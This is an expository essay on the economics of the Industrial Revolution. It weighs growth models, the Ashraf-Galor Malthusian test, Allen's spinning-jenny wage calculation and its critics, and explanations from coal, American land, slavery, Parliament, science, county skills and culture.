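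Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti give luck a smaller role in *Was Prometheus Unbound by Chance?* (1997). Many productive projects, such as a mine or a canal, are worthless until they are complete, and a poor economy can afford only a few. If it puts everything into one project that fails half the time, it has an even chance of ruin. With ten such independent projects, the chance that all fail is about one in a thousand. People in poor economies therefore avoid risky investments, even profitable ones, and capital grows slowly and erratically. A run of successes makes an economy rich enough to spread its risks and take off. Countries typically reach steady growth eventually, and luck determines how long that takes.

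This model predicts that output becomes less volatile as countries grow richer. Pre-industrial incomes did fluctuate more than modern ones, but bad harvests would have made farming economies volatile even if the model were wrong. A better test would be whether investors in economies that grew early could already spread their risks better than investors elsewhere.

### Testing the Malthusian half

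Hansen and Prescott, Galor and Weil, and Jones all assume that before sustained growth began, better technology increased population but not income per person. Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In their model, long-run income per person depends only on the cost of raising children and how much parents want them.

They needed measures of productivity that did not depend on population. For land, they combined the share that is arable with an index of soil and climate. For technology, they used the number of years since people in each country took up farming, since early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. They then estimated how density and income varied with both measures, allowing for latitude, access to water and differences between continents. The density data cover 147 countries in 1500, but only 31 have income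 estimates. The table gives the results for those 31, as the percentage change that goes with a 1 percent increase in each measure.

| | Population density, 1500 | Income per person, 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the start of farming | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Quality of land | 0.58 | 0.04 |

A country that had been farming for twice as long was thus about 2.5 times as densely populated but only 12 percent richer, and the income difference could be due to chance. The results for the years 1 and 1000 are similar. Because some other factor might explain both early farming and dense population, Ashraf and Galor also predicted the date of farming from the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region. The estimated effect on density rose to 2.08 for the 96 countries with the necessary data. Countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 also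 had faster population growth over the following thousand years, but not faster income growth.

With only 31 countries, the income result is imprecise. The margin of error includes an effect of about 0.43, which would make a country with twice as long a farming history a third richer. A more serious concern is that Maddison may have estimated early incomes on Malthusian assumptions, which Ashraf and Galor recognise would compromise their test. They cite his denial that he did this, and they find that the income effects stay small when countries with more income data are given more weight. But this cannot remove the problem, because Maddison did hold income constant for whole continents over long periods.

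The density figures come from McEvedy and Jones, so Guinnane's criticisms apply to them too, and part of the link between farming and density may have been built into the estimates. The test is still good evidence that differences in technology were associated with much larger differences in population than in income, but it is weaker evidence that differences in technology had no effect on income.

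Economists also dispute how fast the Malthusian mechanism worked. A study of 17 European countries between 900 and 1870, described on VoxEU, found that income closed 2 to 3 percent of the gap to its long-run level each year. The effect of a shock would then halve in about 23 to 35 years, compared with more than a century in the English estimates. A golden age lasting two centuries could be the aftermath of a single plague if the slower estimates are right, but would require continual technical progress if the faster ones are.

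None of this helps to choose between the models of the escape from stagnation. As Ashraf and Galor note, the same prediction follows whether technology improves by itself, as in Hansen and Prescott's model, or because population grows, as in Galor and Weil's.

### How the models differ

| Model | Was the escape inevitable? | Was it sudden? | Could the mechanism operate again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Prescott | Yes, if landless technology keeps improving | Yes, about a century | Only with another technology that removes a scarce input |
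| Galor and Weil | Yes, once population is large enough | Slow build-up, then rapid feedback | Not in the same form, and a shrinking population would slow progress |
| Jones | Yes for some parameters, but not the date | Yes, on a scale of millennia | Weakly, since population growth fades |
| Becker and colleagues | No | Yes, after a large shock | Yes, in any country still poor, and it can reverse |
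| Acemoglu and Zilibotti | Usually, but luck sets the date | A take-off after long volatility | Yes, in any country still poor |

Whether the transition to growth is inevitable in a model depends mostly on the model's assumptions, which can hardly be tested against a single world history. It is easier to check how sudden the transition was. According to the English evidence, productivity grew modestly for two centuries before the factories and land gradually became less important, which fits a slow feedback better than a quick switch.

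The models mostly describe changes that can happen only once in the leading economies, such as production ceasing to depend on land or fertility falling from six children to two. The most powerful force in Jones's model, the rising share of output that goes to inventors, is also limited. That share is 5 percent in the model's twentieth century, so it could rise at most twentyfold, which would multiply the flow of ideas by 20^0.75, or about nine. The threshold in Hansen and Prescott's model is the most general of these mechanisms, because it would work equally well for a technology that did not need some other scarce input, such as labour.

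Critics object that economists built these models to reproduce a single event whose outcome they already knew. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, observes that most of them were designed to generate the industrial revolution from two types of production. He also argues that steady growth appears in standard growth models only when economists assume it, as Hansen and Prescott do for the final stage of their model. Jones acknowledges that his exercise has about as many adjustable parameters as data points. None of the five models produces the agricultural revolution as a separate event, so they help little in judging which other transitions might be comparable.

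Galor and Weil reply that it is a useful discipline to cover the whole of development with one model. They argue that separate models can easily fit the facts of their own eras, whereas a unified model must also explain why the first era ended and should predict better. This defence is fair when the predictions concern facts that the modellers did not use. The Indian evidence on schooling meets this standard, as does the comparison of density and income, subject to the reservations about its data. But these tests support only individual links in the models. The modellers fitted the timing of the escape from stagnation or, in Jones's case, got it wrong by most of a century.

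## Explanations from coal, wages, land and overseas trade

Hansen and Prescott modelled incomes as starting to rise once people adopt a technology that needs no land, but they did not specify the technology. Economic historians have proposed more concrete causes, including coal, expensive labour, American farmland and the profits of slavery. Few of these explain all three parts of the transition: why productivity began to grow, why machines first spread in Britain, and why growth continued after the first inventions.

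### Coal and the limit set by land

The historian E. A. Wrigley described England before coal as an "organic economy", in which food, fodder and firewood competed for the same land. Producing more charcoal for ironmaking left less land for grain. Better farming could ease this competition, but yearly plant growth still limited total output. Coal, by contrast, comes from plants that grew over millions of years, and it can be mined from a small area of land.

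Energy use per person in England and Wales rose from roughly 20 gigajoules a year in the 1560s to nearly 100 in the 1850s. An adult's food supplies about 4 gigajoules a year. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in 1800 with firewood would have taken woodland covering about a third of England, and that by 1850 it would have taken one and a half times the country's area. These comparisons somewhat overstate how much England depended on coal, since without it people would have used less energy, built better stoves or imported timber. But these measures could hardly have replaced coal, which by then supplied most of the country's energy.

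Coal therefore helps explain why growth continued while the population more than tripled, and the shrinking role of land in the English productivity estimates fits this account. Coal is less convincing as the reason growth began, because English productivity started to rise around 1600, when coal still supplied only a small share of energy and people used it mainly for heat. Coal could not drive machinery until engineers built steam engines, and the first successful cotton-spinning machines ran on muscle or water. Coal also does not explain by itself why Britain came first, because Belgium, Germany and China had large deposits too.

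### Allen's calculation for a spinning machine

Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive compared with capital and coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines and fuel. He estimates that wages relative to the cost of capital were similar in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, but up to two and a half times as high in England by the eighteenth century.

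His main test is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. It let one woman turn many spindles from a single wheel. A spinning wheel cost about a shilling and a jenny with 24 spindles about 70 shillings, so buying a jenny meant spending far more on equipment to save labour. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) calculates whether the purchase was worthwhile.

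1. A woman spinning part-time at a wheel puts in the equivalent of 100 full days a year.
2. A jenny triples her output per hour, so she can spin the same yarn in 33 days and save 67.
3. At the English wage of 6¼ pence a day, she saves 417 pence a year. Repairs cost 84 pence, which leaves 333.
4. The jenny costs 840 pence and lasts ten years. Its yearly return is the *r* that solves 840 = 333/(1 + *r*) + 333/(1 + *r*)² + … + 333/(1 + *r*)¹⁰, which is 38 percent.
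5. In France, a spinner earns 9 sous a day and a jenny costs 2,800 sous. She saves 600 sous a year and pays 280 for repairs, so the return is only 2.5 percent.

Other investments returned about 15 percent, so the jenny was a good investment in England but a poor one in France. For India, Allen estimated a return of −5.2 percent, though he had to infer the price of a jenny there. Some of his other inputs are also rough, such as the repair costs, which he took from a hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s.

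The calculation fits the pattern of adoption. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The size of the industry alone does not explain the gap, since the French cotton industry was more than half as large as the British one. Nor does ignorance, since French officials had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. Allen argues that the same prices explain where the machine was invented. He estimates that developing it cost no more than £500, but nobody had reason to spend even that where the machine would lose money. The Dutch also had high wages, but they had no cotton industry to use it in.

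Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that nobody would buy an expensive machine and leave it idle for 332 days a year. If the spinner instead still works 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France. The jenny is then profitable in both countries, so prices no longer explain why the French did not adopt it.

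These results differ only because of the number of days the jenny is assumed to be used each year. A day on the jenny produces as much yarn as three days at the wheel, so each day of use saves two days' wages. On Allen's figures, a jenny had to run for about 20 days a year in England and about 47 in France to earn a 15 percent return. Allen originally assumed 33 days, which is between the two, while Gragnolati and colleagues assume 100, which is well above both.

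Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that their assumption about working time is more realistic, but replies that cotton also has to be cleaned, carded (combed into loose strands) and reeled. He estimates that a pound of yarn took about two days of work, only one of them spent spinning. A woman who did every step herself would run a jenny on about 24 days out of 100, enough for it to pay for itself in England but not in France. If she could hire neighbours to do the carding, she could run it long enough to pay for itself in France as well. Prices therefore gave English spinners a stronger reason to buy a jenny, but French spinners would have lost money on one only if it stood idle most of the year.

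### What hand spinners earned

A more damaging criticism is that English spinners earned less than Allen assumed. He had taken his wage figures largely from travellers, pamphleteers and other contemporary commentators. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' earnings, most of them from the accounts of merchants, workhouses and spinning schools. Using recorded piece rates and their own estimates of output, they calculated that most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. They put the women's output at less than half a pound of yarn a day, whereas Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner produced a pound and earned 8 pence in the middle of the century.

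If spinners earned 3½ pence for a full day's work instead of 6¼, the return on a spinning jenny in England in Allen's original calculation would fall from 38 percent to about 12 percent, less than other investments paid.

Allen replies that the new data include many part-time workers, and that nobody knows how many hours they spun. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time. At 8 pence for a full day, she would earn 3.2 pence a day, about what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objects that spinning schools taught beginners and that charities employed women who could not support themselves, so neither group shows what an experienced spinner could do.

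To support his estimate of a pound a day, Allen used Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade, which put the price of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. He divided this by the daily pay of women servants, about 8.3 pence, and concluded that the work took 1.09 days. This calculation assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which is part of what the two sides dispute. An 1899 American government survey of hand production gives a similar figure of 1.15 days, but few hand spinners of cotton can have remained by then to supply the data.

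Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread* (2020), found better evidence in the same passage of Guest. Guest wrote that a weaver used 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days and needed three adults to prepare and spin it. If half of their labour went into spinning, each full-time spinner produced 0.57 pounds a day. Thomas Jefferson's records show a similar rate. The enslaved women he made spin from dawn to dusk in Virginia averaged half a pound of cotton a day.

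Half a pound a day seems more accurate than a pound, but this doesn't by itself refute Allen's case for the jenny. At Guest's price, a spinner producing 0.57 pounds would earn about 5 pence a day, and the return on the jenny would still be about 28 percent. Humphries and Schneider also point out that French wages need checking against actual payments, because Allen's French figure comes from the English traveller Arthur Young.

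The evidence on timing is much worse for Allen. In 2015 he published a series in which spinners' earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, just as the new machines were spreading, but he left that figure out of his 2018 reply. Humphries and Schneider have since gathered 2,187 piece rates. These avoid the problem of unknown hours because merchants paid by the pound of yarn, however long it took to spin. After allowing for differences in fibre, worker and type of source, they find no upward trend and no jump around 1760. Any rise came in the early eighteenth century and soon faded.

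Rising spinning costs therefore cannot explain why Hargreaves built his machine in the 1760s. Other historians have suggested that manufacturers wanted more even yarn, or machines that let children produce nearly as much as adults. Allen argues against theories that stress cheap labour, because low wages should have discouraged a machine whose whole purpose was to save women's work. His argument holds if wages were the only motive, but it doesn't rule out a desire for better yarn.

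Researchers also dispute wages outside spinning. Judy Stephenson found that London building contractors kept part of what they charged for their men, so workers may have earned up to 30 percent less than the standard series shows. Allen calculates that her evidence would lower the figures by 8 percent for craftsmen and 17 percent for labourers, and doubts that even these reductions are warranted. He points to signs that ordinary people were living better, such as the rise in wheat's share of English bread consumption from 20 percent in 1688 to 62.5 percent in 1764. This is reasonable evidence that England was relatively rich, but it is little help in estimating what spinners earned.

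Allen's thesis best explains why British producers adopted machines faster than their competitors. It cannot explain why growth began, because high wages were partly a result of earlier growth. Allen himself attributes them to a trade boom that Britain's imperial policies created. The theory may also help explain why growth continued, since engineers could keep improving a machine once people were using it. Within about 15 years of the first 12-spindle jennies, workshops had models with 80 or more.

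### England and the Yangzi delta

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argued in 2000 that scholars should compare England with the Yangzi delta around Shanghai, China's richest region, rather than with China as a whole, which was about as large and varied as Europe. He held that England and the delta were about equally prosperous until around 1800 and that both were running short of land. In his account, England escaped this shortage because it had accessible coal and could import goods from the Americas that took a lot of land to produce. By his estimate, replacing the cotton that Britain imported in 1830 with home-grown wool would have taken over 23 million acres, more than all the country's farmland.

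Later income estimates put the divergence earlier. Broadberry and Fukao report that income per person in the delta was 75 percent above the Chinese average in the 1820s, and they apply that ratio to earlier years to estimate income in China's leading region. The table applies the ratio to their figures for China, in 1990 international dollars.

| Year | Yangzi delta | Great Britain | Netherlands |
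|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1,503 | 1,037 | 2,049 |
| 1700 | 1,906 | 1,513 | 1,620 |
| 1750 | 1,311 | 1,695 | 1,812 |
| 1800 | 1,145 | 2,097 | 2,008 |

On these figures the delta was still richer than Britain in 1700, but Britain was 29 percent ahead by 1750 and 83 percent ahead by 1800. Pomeranz now accepts that the gap opened in the eighteenth century, though he notes that this is much later than historians used to believe.

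Much of the gap came from a fall in Chinese incomes. If the delta had kept its estimated 1700 income, Britain would have been only 10 percent ahead in 1800. Neither British coal nor American land explains why China became poorer. The fall in the delta may be partly an artefact of the fixed ratio. If population grew fastest in China's poorer provinces, the national average would have dropped even if the delta had not become poorer. The delta would then have been less rich in 1700 than the table's estimate, and Europe's lead would have begun earlier.

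An early lead is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on American land. Britain imported only about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the 1750s, compared with 18 million in 1786, so cotton was saving little land when Britain overtook the delta. Northwestern Europe was also pulling away from the rest of the continent well before then. Prados de la Escosura and Rodriguez-Caballero (2020), in *Growth, War, and Pandemics*, place that divergence between the early seventeenth century and the Napoleonic Wars. Pomeranz's argument works better for the nineteenth century, when imported cotton let the textile industry grow beyond what British pasture could have supported with wool.

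### Slavery and overseas trade

Enslaved people grew most of that American cotton, as well as the sugar and tobacco that Britain had imported for longer. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery had paid for British industry. Critics replied that the slave trade was too small to have done so, since conventional estimates put its profits at about 0.5 percent of GDP. Barbara Solow estimated that the profits from owning slaves, rather than trading them, were about 5 percent of GDP, or roughly 80 percent of all domestic investment. Other historians doubted that the plantations made much money.

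Many other things changed in Britain at the same time, so national totals cannot settle the argument. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) instead compares places within England and Wales. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it compensated the owners, and the compensation records show where they lived and how many people each had enslaved. The study divides England and Wales into 849 areas of 200 square kilometres and finds more manufacturing and more cotton mills where slaveholders were concentrated.

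Prosperous places might have had more money to invest in plantations, so the researchers looked for differences in slavery wealth that arose by chance.

1. Winds largely determined how long a slave ship took to cross the Atlantic. On longer voyages water ran out and disease spread, and ten extra days raised the death rate among the captives by 2.3 percentage points.
2. Deaths reduced the traders' profits, and those with bad voyages were more likely to leave the business. After five voyages, over a third of owners with below-median mortality continued, compared with under a fifth of the others.
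3. Traders often moved to a port but kept ties to their family's home area. The researchers used family trees to locate the ancestors of 825 traders.
4. They then compared areas whose traders had been lucky with areas whose traders had been unlucky, allowing for the number of traders' ancestors in each.

Areas with luckier traders had more slaveholding in 1833. According to the estimates, doubling the number of people enslaved by an area's residents raised property values there by 17 percent, manufacturing's share of employment by 17 percentage points, and the number of cotton mills in the late 1830s by 62 percent.

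These areas had not been richer in 1086 or 1334, before Britain entered the slave trade. The effects were also much smaller in places where traders had ancestors but nobody held slaves in 1833, which suggests that the wealth mattered more than any inherited taste for risk. But the estimated effect on property values is nearly five times as large as in a simple comparison of areas. Heblich and colleagues say this is because their method gives most weight to small places with little other capital, where extra money made the most difference. If so, the estimates exaggerate the effect in a typical area.

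Local effects also cannot be added up to give a national effect, because workers and businesses that moved to one district left another. Heblich and colleagues therefore used a model in which plantation owners respond to profits by accumulating capital and investing part of it in local manufacturing. They estimate that slavery had raised British income by 3.5 percent by 1833, equivalent to about a decade of growth at the time. Income rose by more than 40 percent in the places most involved in slavery. Nationally, capitalists' income rose by 11 percent, while landowners' income fell slightly.

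A gain of 3.5 percent is substantial but much too small to be the main cause of British growth. On Broadberry and Fukao's figures, income per person rose by 39 percent in the eighteenth century alone. The evidence is also weaker for the first stage of industrialisation. When the researchers used only deaths predicted from the weather, the effect on cotton mills in 1788 was no longer statistically significant, though the effect in the 1830s remained strong. Wealth from slavery probably helped British industry expand and influenced where it did so. It does not explain why Britain industrialised first, since other countries' ships carried more than half of the Africans transported across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807.

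The 3.5 percent estimate covers only the effect of being able to invest in plantations. The model holds world prices fixed, so it leaves out any benefit to British mills from cheaper cotton, including cotton from the American South, where most slaveholders were not British. It also leaves out any effect of colonial trade on British wages, the starting point of Allen's explanation. The total contribution of overseas trade could therefore be considerably larger, but adding Pomeranz's acres to the slavery estimate would not give that total, because both include some of the same plantations.

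## Explanations from institutions, knowledge and culture

Overseas trade may have mattered more for its political effects than for its profits. One influential view is that merchants who grew rich from Atlantic trade forced their kings to accept limits on royal power, and that those limits made it safe to invest. This view holds only if trade helped make property secure and secure property made economies grow.

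### Parliament and the king's debts

The best-known argument about secure property concerns the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and gained control over the crown's finances. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that lenders avoid a powerful ruler who can break his promises, and his subjects hesitate to build up wealth that he might take. He can try to earn a reputation for keeping his word, but a king who is losing a war cares more about raising money now than about being able to borrow later, so he needs rules that he cannot change alone.

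The early Stuart kings could change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and then paid nothing for several years. The crown later cut the rate to 8 percent and repaid the loan only in 1628. After 1688 the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. Government debt rose from £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 percent of national income. Yet the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. Lenders are unlikely to have lent so much more at lower rates unless they thought the risk had fallen.

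This is good evidence about public borrowing but little evidence about productivity. Much of the borrowed money went to a war with France, and North and Weingast acknowledge that data on general economic activity were too sparse for a major test. Their indirect evidence is that private interest rates roughly followed public ones, and lower private rates would have made more projects worth starting.

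If English productivity growth began around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, the settlement of 1688 came almost a century too late to have started it. Growth would have begun just as the Stuarts were starting to default on their forced loans. Bouscasse and colleagues also cite Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, who find that the share of English workers in farming began its long fall at about the same time. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking instead at earlier changes, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the spread of printing and literacy, and the expansion of international trade. Their wage and population data cannot show which of these mattered.

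The settlement may still have kept growth going, which is closer to what North and Weingast claimed. They wrote that the English economy was already expanding and that the rules had to change for development to continue. On Crafts and Mills's estimates, income per person grew more slowly after 1707 than in the four decades before. The lack of an obvious spurt is what we would expect if the settlement's main effect was to prevent a collapse.

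It is also unclear how much 1688 changed. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts deliberate redesign with Friedrich Hayek's view that the new laws summed up what had already evolved, and calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant. If Hayek is right, an institutional explanation could fit the timing, but it would need evidence that property was becoming more secure by about 1600. The forced loans suggest the opposite, at least for people who lent to the king.

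### Atlantic merchants against monarchs

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, try to explain why some countries limited their rulers and others did not. They accept that profits from ocean trade were small relative to national income, but argue that they were large enough to give merchants political power. Where the crown was already fairly weak, as in England and the Netherlands, private traders earned the profits and used them to weaken it further. Dutch merchants, for example, helped pay for the army that fought off Spain. The stronger crowns of Portugal and Spain kept the trade for themselves. Portugal made Asian spices a royal monopoly, and Spain ran its colonial trade through a single government house in Seville.

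They measured prosperity mainly by urbanisation in 24 European countries between 1300 and 1850. In simplified form, their equation is:

urbanisation = country effect + year effect + *a* × (Western Europe, by year) + *b* × (Atlantic trader, by year)

The country effect captures anything permanent about a country, such as its climate, and the year effect captures anything that happened everywhere at once. The coefficient *b* measures how far Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain had pulled ahead of the other countries by each date, compared with 1300 and 1400.

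By 1850, urbanisation had risen about 8.5 percentage points more in these five countries than in the rest. They had shown no significant lead in 1500, before ocean trade became important. Once the equation allows for Atlantic trade, Western Europe's gain over Eastern Europe shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9 and could be due to chance. Countries that were going to grow anyway might also have been the ones that took up Atlantic trade, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis using the length of each country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, and found similar results.

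If Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson are right, trade should have helped most where rulers already faced limits. They scored the limits on each monarchy from 1 (no regular limits) to 7 (a ruler with no more power than the bodies that held him to account) and averaged the scores for 1400 and 1500. On their estimates, a tenfold increase in Atlantic voyages lowered urbanisation by about 2 percentage points in a trading country with a score of 1. The same increase raised urbanisation by nearly 3 points in a country with a score of 2 and by more than 7 in one with a score of 3. Venice and Genoa had limited government but no easy access to the Atlantic, and they did not benefit.

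The pattern fits the theory, but it depends on very few countries. Only five were Atlantic traders, and two did especially well. Excluding Britain halves the estimated effect in 1850. The researchers also scored the early monarchies themselves, mostly from a historical encyclopedia, knowing which countries had later grown rich.

The order of events is another difficulty. The explanation requires that trade first strengthened merchants, who then changed the constitution, and that growth followed. But the five trading countries' lead in limits on rulers is small and uncertain until 1750, then jumps to two points on the seven-point scale by 1800. Much of that jump probably comes from France, the most populous of the five, where the Revolution had ended absolute monarchy. If countries are compared by coastline instead, the political change appears by 1700, but that is still a century too late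 to explain the start of growth in England.

### Science and craft

Secure property gives people a reason to invent, but they also need to know enough to succeed. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that before the eighteenth century people often knew that a technique worked without knowing why. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, he distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and drawings, from propositional knowledge, which explains the regularities in nature that make techniques work.

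Mokyr holds that feedback between scientific knowledge and technology turned occasional inventions into a continuous flow. A craftsman who has only a recipe can improve it by trial and error, but he cannot tell which trials are hopeless and may spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine. If he understands the principle, he can rule out such attempts and see where else the method might work. Engineers improved the steam engine, for example, with the help of new insights into air pressure and vacuums. Better instruments and machines in turn give scientists new things to measure and explain.

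In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2017) describes the earlier world as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". He argues that Malthusian pressure also held back growth, as did the invaders and greedy rulers whom prosperous regions attracted. Growth from wider trade was limited because each further improvement in markets brought a smaller gain.

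Historians disagree about how much science contributed before 1800. Mokyr thinks it mattered but accepts that its influence was uneven. Textile machinery needed little of it, and railway and steam pioneers such as George Stephenson and Richard Trevithick had little or no formal training. Water power supports his view better. It improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then rapidly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to use careful experiments and mathematics. By contrast, the historian John Harris argued that French scientists for a time gave steelmakers useless advice, and that Britain did better by relying on tinkerers.

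Examples like these cannot establish how much science mattered overall, but the timing test applies to science as well as to Parliament. English productivity had been rising for about sixty years when the Royal Society, England's first lasting scientific academy, began in 1660, and for over a century when Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712. Mokyr's account therefore explains why growth continued more convincingly than why it began.

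Mokyr has also argued that Europe's political divisions protected new ideas. Rulers and churches persecuted thinkers in many parts of the world, but a European facing persecution could cross a border and publish from there. René Descartes spent most of his working life in the Netherlands, and Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. Scholars also corresponded across borders, so people elsewhere could still read ideas that one ruler had suppressed. This could help explain why science advanced in Europe, but not why industry began in Britain. Europe had also been divided for a thousand years before 1600, so division alone was not enough. Rivalry between states also led to the wars that devastated southern Germany and the southern Netherlands.

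### Which English counties industrialised

Mokyr's account also requires people who can turn a design into a working machine. Mokyr (2021) attributes Britain's superior technical skills chiefly to apprenticeship. If such skills mattered, industry should have grown fastest where they were most common. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) tests this prediction across England's 41 counties.

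1. They measured industrialisation by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.
2. To estimate earlier skills, they used the 1851 census to find what share of men in their sixties, by county of birth, were mechanics and toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.
3. They compared textile employment with skills, with farm labourers' wages in the 1760s, and with the size of nearby markets, allowing for latitude and access to coal and water power.
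4. New mills might have attracted mechanics, rather than the reverse. They therefore also predicted each county's skills from what it cost to become an apprentice watchmaker in 1750–80. Fees should have been lower where many skilled masters competed for apprentices.

A county with a 1 percent larger share of mechanics had about a 2 percent larger share of its men in textiles, and one with 1 percent higher wages had about a 6 percent smaller share. At that rate, a county with wages 10 percent lower than an otherwise identical county would have had nearly twice the share of men in textiles. Skills, wages and the other basic measures explained 70 percent of the variation between counties. Literacy, local banks, distance from coal and the number of lawyers (a rough sign of secure property) explained very little more. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reach the same conclusions about skills, wages,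 literacy, banks and coal in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

The woollen industry illustrates the result. Gloucestershire dominated it in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics and failed to mechanise, and West Yorkshire, which had many mechanics, took over the trade. As a further check, Kelly and colleagues looked at industries whose technology was not changing, such as shoemaking and woodworking, and found that skills and low wages explained little about where they were located.

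The evidence on skills has weaknesses. The main measure describes men who trained after the first cotton mills had opened. Apprenticeship fees avoid this timing problem, but fees and latitude together account for less than a quarter of the variation in skills, so the estimate based on fees is imprecise. The number of watchmakers and gunsmiths also explains little, although these trades are central to the theory. Kelly and colleagues reply that many of these craftsmen had become machine builders by 1851, or had trained the men who did.

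Kelly and colleagues' county evidence shows that, within England, high wages did not attract textile mills. They say this helps to put to rest theories such as Allen's, that expensive labour encouraged mechanisation. That goes too far, because Allen compared Britain with France and India. A machine that paid for itself in Britain but not in France could still have spread fastest in the parts of Britain with the lowest wages.

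The study also suggests that England's average real wages stagnated because falls in farming counties offset increases in industrialising ones. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in industrialising counties and by 15 to 25 percent in farming counties, while prices rose by about 50 percent. If prices rose equally everywhere, real wages increased by 20 to 27 percent in the industrialising counties and fell by 17 to 23 percent in the farming ones.

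Kelly and colleagues attribute the skills to poor soil in the north, which pushed people into manufacturing, and to cheap coal, which had supported metalworking there for centuries. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid, in *The Wheels of Change* (2022), trace them further back, to medieval watermills and the wrights (skilled carpenters and mechanics) who served them. They find that both helped determine where English industry was located from the thirteenth century to the eve of the Industrial Revolution. If the skills were that old, something else must explain why productivity did not rise until about 1600.

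### Respect for commerce and the children of the rich

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks the decisive change was in what people respected. In her account, European elites had long looked down on trade. First in the Netherlands and then in England, people came to see buying, selling and inventing as honourable, and left ordinary people freer to try new ventures. Much of her evidence comes from plays, novels and the changing meaning of words. "Honest", for example, once described a person of high standing and later came to mean truthful.

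McCloskey also argues for culture by elimination, holding that coal, trade, saving and property rights were each too small or too old to explain such an enormous rise in incomes. This is a fair objection to explanations that rely on just one of them, but causes that are weak separately may be powerful together, so ruling them out one at a time does not leave culture as the only candidate. People may also have begun to admire merchants only after merchants were rich and held office. To tell whether respect led to success or followed it, researchers would need dated measures of attitudes in several countries, including some that did not grow.

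A related theory, Max Weber's claim that Protestantism encouraged capitalism, is easier to test because the date of each country's conversion is known. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a separate path of urbanisation after 1600 for mainly Protestant countries. The difference from other countries was at most marginally significant, and the effect of Atlantic trade remained.

Gregory Clark, whose wage series appears in much of the English evidence, proposes a slower cultural change. In English wills from around 1600, the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were not enough high positions for all these children, so many moved down in society. Clark argues that they took with them habits such as patience, hard work and thrift, either learned from their parents or inherited genetically. As evidence that people became more patient, he cites the long decline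 in interest rates since the Middle Ages.

This mechanism works only if children keep enough of what their parents pass on. Suppose the richer half of the population is also the more patient half and has twice as many children. Weighted by number of children, the average parent is then about 0.27 standard deviations more patient than the population average. If children inherit 40 percent of that difference, average patience rises by about 0.11 standard deviations in one generation. It could rise by two standard deviations over twenty generations, but only if each generation starts from the new average. If children instead drift back towards a fixed social norm, the total gain never exceeds 0.18 standard deviations. Clark's theory therefore depends heavily on how people pass on such habits, which cannot be determined from wills.

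Interest rates are also ambiguous evidence, since they fall when lending becomes safer as well as when people become more patient. Incomes in Japan and later in China grew quickly once growth began, even though Clark himself believes that the rich there had more surviving children than the poor by a smaller margin than in England. A country therefore did not need centuries of this process to adopt modern industry, though the process might still have mattered for inventing it.

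### Inferring causes from one event

Many possible causes of the first transition to modern growth changed together in a single country, England. Between about 1550 and 1700, it became Protestant and more literate, mined more coal, traded across the Atlantic, and acquired a stronger Parliament and a much larger capital. English history alone therefore cannot show which of these changes mattered.

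Nicholas Crafts argued in 1977, writing about England and France, that it may be a mistake to assume that the country that industrialised first had the best chance of doing so. A theory cannot gain much support from explaining why Britain came first. Suppose one theory gives Britain a two-thirds chance of industrialising before France, while another gives each country an even chance. Someone who at first finds the theories equally plausible should, after learning that Britain came first, give the first theory a probability of only 57 percent.

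Countries where growth began and then stopped are useful test cases because they had some of the supposed causes of growth. The Dutch Republic had most of them. Merchants ran its towns, and Holland could borrow £5 million at 4 percent while the English crown was paying between 6 and 30 percent on small short-term loans. Dutch growth still ended in the eighteenth century. Mokyr blames war debts, the trade barriers of larger neighbours, and domestic groups that protected their own privileges. Secure lending and respect for commerce were therefore not enough to sustain growth.

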